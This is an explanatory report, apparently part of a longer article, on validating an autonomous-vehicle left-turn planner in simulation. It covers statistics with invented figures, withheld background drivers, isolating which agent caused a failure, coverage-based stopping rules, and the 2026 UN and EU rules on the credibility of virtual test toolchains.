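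If 20 of the 1,000 turns with speeding drivers end in a collision, the collision rate for those turns is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%. If speeding drivers are present in 1% of real turns, they contribute between 120 and 310 collisions per million turns. If none of the other 7,000 simulated turns ends in a collision, the rate without speeding drivers could still be as high as 3/7,000, which would add another 420 per million. The tester can claim that the planner would collide in roughly 120 to 730 of every million turns, provided that real drivers behave like the simulated ones.

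More runs with speeding drivers would hardly narrow this range, since most of the uncertainty comes from the ordinary turns. A company that accepts at most 100 collisions per million turns can reject the planner on this evidence. But showing that a better planner collides less than once in a million turns would take about 3 million ordinary turns without a collision, which is more than this budget allows.

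### A table in place of an average

For the ranking, both planners drive through the same 500 scenes in four kinds of traffic. The assertive drivers in the last row learned by self-play with a reward that favours making progress. These are the numbers of successful turns in this invented example:

| Traffic | Current planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 440 | 431 |
| IDM | 452 | 490 |
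| Learned from recordings | 450 | 464 |
| Assertive | 446 | 415 |
| Average | 447 | 450 |

The new planner is slightly ahead on average. From the rows, it seems to do better among drivers who make room and worse among drivers who don't, as expected if it pulls out into short gaps and relies on others to brake. The tester can check this explanation in the braking log.

The average also depends on how many kinds of traffic the tester included. If the tester added a second kind of IDM traffic with the same results as the first, the new planner's lead would grow from 3 turns to 10, although neither planner had changed. It is safer to set a minimum for each row and fail any planner that misses one.

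Using the same scenes for both planners makes small differences easier to detect. With learned traffic, the current planner fails 50 times and the new one 36. If the two sets of scenes were unrelated, the difference of 14 would be 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But suppose both planners fail in the same 30 scenes. Then only the current planner fails in another 20, and only the new one in another 6. The standard error of the difference is now about √(20 + 6) ≈ 5.1, and 14 is 2.7 times that. The tester can claim that the new planner is better in this traffic, but not in general. The difference of 9 with replayed traffic may well be chance.

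### Traffic that the planner has never met

The assertive drivers are useful partly because the company withheld them from the planner's developers, who trained and tuned the planner with the other agent types. A planner can learn the habits of the agents it trains with, as the self-play planners in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* did.

Melting Pot is a set of games that DeepMind released in 2021 for testing multi-agent reinforcement learning. Developers can train their agents in a game however they like, but not with the background agents used in the test. DeepMind trained those agents beforehand and fixed their policies. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, which are the minority in some tests and the majority in others. Both cases can arise in traffic, since a single driverless car may turn across a line of human drivers, and most of the cars at a depot may run the same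 planner.

The withheld drivers need different habits, such as shorter gaps or later braking. Changing only the random seed isn't enough, because the same policy will still brake for the ego vehicle at about the same moment. The withheld drivers also have to resemble real ones, or a planner's failure among them isn't evidence of how it would perform in real traffic.

A withheld population also becomes a less reliable test with repeated use. Suppose the company tests ten equally good versions of a planner on the 500 scenes and keeps the best. If each succeeds 90% of the time and their results vary independently, chance alone will raise the winner's score about 10 successes above its true level. The company can slow this decline by using the population only before a release, and by telling the developers whether the planner passed but not which scenes it failed.

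### Repeating a failure among other agents

The adversarial search might find a collision in which the ego vehicle sets off into a 4.5 s gap, but the oncoming car then accelerates at 3 m/s² and arrives after 3.3 s, while the ego vehicle is still in the lane. To find out how much this failure depends on the adversary, the tester restores the scene from just before the ego vehicle set off and gives the oncoming car a different controller.

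Replayed and IDM cars need only one run each if the simulation is repeatable. Learned and assertive drivers need several, because they draw their moves at random. With 19 runs for each of these two, checking one failure against all four types takes 40 runs, so the reserve of 2,000 runs is enough to check 50 failures.

If a planner collides both with an adversary that accelerates towards it during a turn and with a third of the learned drivers, it leaves too little margin for ordinary variation, and the developers should fix it soon. If it collides only with the adversary, they need to know how often real drivers accelerate towards a turning car, and whether a careful driver would have avoided the collision. If a collision happens in replayed traffic but not with any of the reactive drivers, it probably happened only because replayed cars don't respond to the planner.

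A failure that disappears when the scene is rerun with other types of agent may still be real. An IDM car, for example, reacts faster than a person, so it may avoid a collision that a human driver would not. Even if none of the 19 learned drivers collides with the ego vehicle, the true collision rate in that scene could be as high as 15%. The tester should therefore keep the original run and repeat it after every software change.

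### Changing one agent at a time

Sometimes the tester needs to know which road user triggered a failure. Suppose the ego vehicle stops halfway across the oncoming lane and a car in that lane hits it. A second car is following the first, a pedestrian is waiting to cross the side road, and another car is waiting behind the ego vehicle. The tester repeats the run four times, changing the controller of a different agent each time.

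When the pedestrian stands still instead of stepping out, the ego vehicle completes the turn. The planner had evidently set off without making sure it could leave the oncoming lane. When the first oncoming driver brakes earlier, there is also no collision, but the ego vehicle still stops in the lane. A tester who looked only for collisions would blame the pedestrian and the driver equally, so it is better to compare what the planner did in each run.

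Changing one agent at a time can miss causes that overlap. If two pedestrians step out together and the planner would stop for either, replacing just one of them makes no difference. Trying every combination of controllers solves this. With two controllers per agent, four agents take 16 runs, and each extra agent doubles the number.

When a tester swaps one agent's controller and keeps the others fixed, the other agents may still move differently, because reactive agents respond to the change. Mixing agent types can also create failures. If a learned driver brakes for the ego vehicle, a replayed car following behind may run into the learned one. Among the requirements of traffic simulation that earlier surveys had not fully addressed, Rahmani and colleagues list consistent interaction among different kinds of agents and credible behaviour after somebody intervenes in the scene. Swapping a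 controller is one such intervention.

### When to stop testing

Coverage can help the tester decide when a set of runs is large enough. Franco-Vivo distinguishes three kinds. Scenario coverage measures how many different scenarios the tests include. Situation coverage measures how many different starting layouts and momentary conditions they produce. Action coverage measures how varied the agents' actions are in response to their surroundings. In his experiments, scenario coverage provided no information beyond what situation coverage had shown.

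For the left turn, the tester could define a situation by the gap (ten ranges), the oncoming car's speed (five ranges), the pedestrian (absent, waiting or crossing) and whether a parked van blocks the view. These combine to give the 300 situations in the budget, and the scripts cover each of them once. If random agents were equally likely to produce any of the situations in each run, it would take about 1,900 runs on average to see them all, and 1,700 runs would miss about one on average.

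The tester usually doesn't know how many situations are left to find. A useful estimate of the chance that the next run produces a new one is

f₁/n,

where n is the number of runs so far and f₁ is the number of situations that have come up exactly once. If six situations have come up once in 1,700 runs, the chance is about 0.4%, and the tester may decide to stop. But the estimate applies only to the agents that produced those runs. If the simulated drivers never speed, the number will fall towards zero without a single speeding driver.

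Even tests that cover every situation can miss faults. If a fault appears in 5% of runs in one situation, the tester needs 59 runs of that situation to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Doing this for all 300 situations would take 17,700 runs, nearly the whole budget. The tester can save runs by concentrating on situations where the outcome is in doubt, such as gaps close to the shortest one the planner accepts.

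Random agents reach high coverage because the usual measures count what the agents do, whether or not the planner has to respond. A car that changes speed at random soon produces every combination of speed and gap, but the planner has no decision to make if these occur while the ego vehicle is still approaching the junction. At Franco-Vivo's success rates for single pedestrians, 1,700 runs would include about 65 useful tests with random agents and 272 with Q-learning.

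A better stopping rule for the left turn counts a situation only if the ego vehicle is at the line and free to go when the gap appears. The tester should also count the planner's actions separately, such as waiting, turning, or giving up a turn it had begun. If the planner never gave up a turn in 20,000 runs, the tests provide no evidence that it can give one up safely.

### What regulators require

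On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, and that the vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human.

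The rules take two legal forms. One is UN Regulation No. 185, still a draft as of October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. It would then take effect at the end of January 2027, a much longer wait than the "roughly one month" UN News expected.

The other is a global technical regulation for countries that belong to a separate agreement, including the United States. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the regulation. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing.

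Japan's representative told the forum that both drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict pass or fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

A June 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. London, who works for the simulation software vendor rFpro, writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft sets no fixed level of fidelity, but manufacturers would be expected to state their assumptions and uncertainties and explain any mismatch with real tests.

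Similar rules already apply in Europe. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, the assessment of a toolchain covers what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how well trained its users are, and whether it suits the system being tested. United Nations Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, also has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

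Background agents are part of the toolchain, so criteria like these should apply to them too. For the left turn, the company could state that its replayed cars never brake for the ego vehicle and that its IDM cars have no reaction time. It could also compare how hard its learned drivers brake for a turning car with how hard recorded drivers did, because excellent physics and camera images don't guarantee realistic braking.

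The new UN regulation also makes coverage part of the evidence. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes it as requiring the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to drive. Assessors look at the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests. Manufacturers can measure coverage of both the scenarios used in the tests and the driving skills the system demonstrates. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing these passages.

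The regulation leaves the choice of metric to the manufacturer. The European Commission has proposed guidance that would let assessors evaluate coverage by operating environment, driving skill, type of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a footnote states that none of these is enough by itself. A company that reported only its 300 starting situations would therefore have measured only one aspect of coverage.

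GlobalAutoRegs reports that assessors can also ask for variations on the manufacturer's scenarios, such as different starting conditions or parameter ranges, as long as the toolchain can handle them. This has some of the benefits of withheld traffic, because the manufacturer can't tune the planner to variations it hasn't seen. The text mentions starting conditions, parameters and assumptions about the environment, so an assessor who wanted to replace the IDM cars with assertive drivers would probably have to argue that the choice of agent is an assumption about the environment.

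GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum's working group on automated vehicles was reviewing a revised version of the guidance in September 2026. It also reports that negotiators in separate talks about letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other UN vehicle rules have yet to agree on the levels of credibility and the safety margins.
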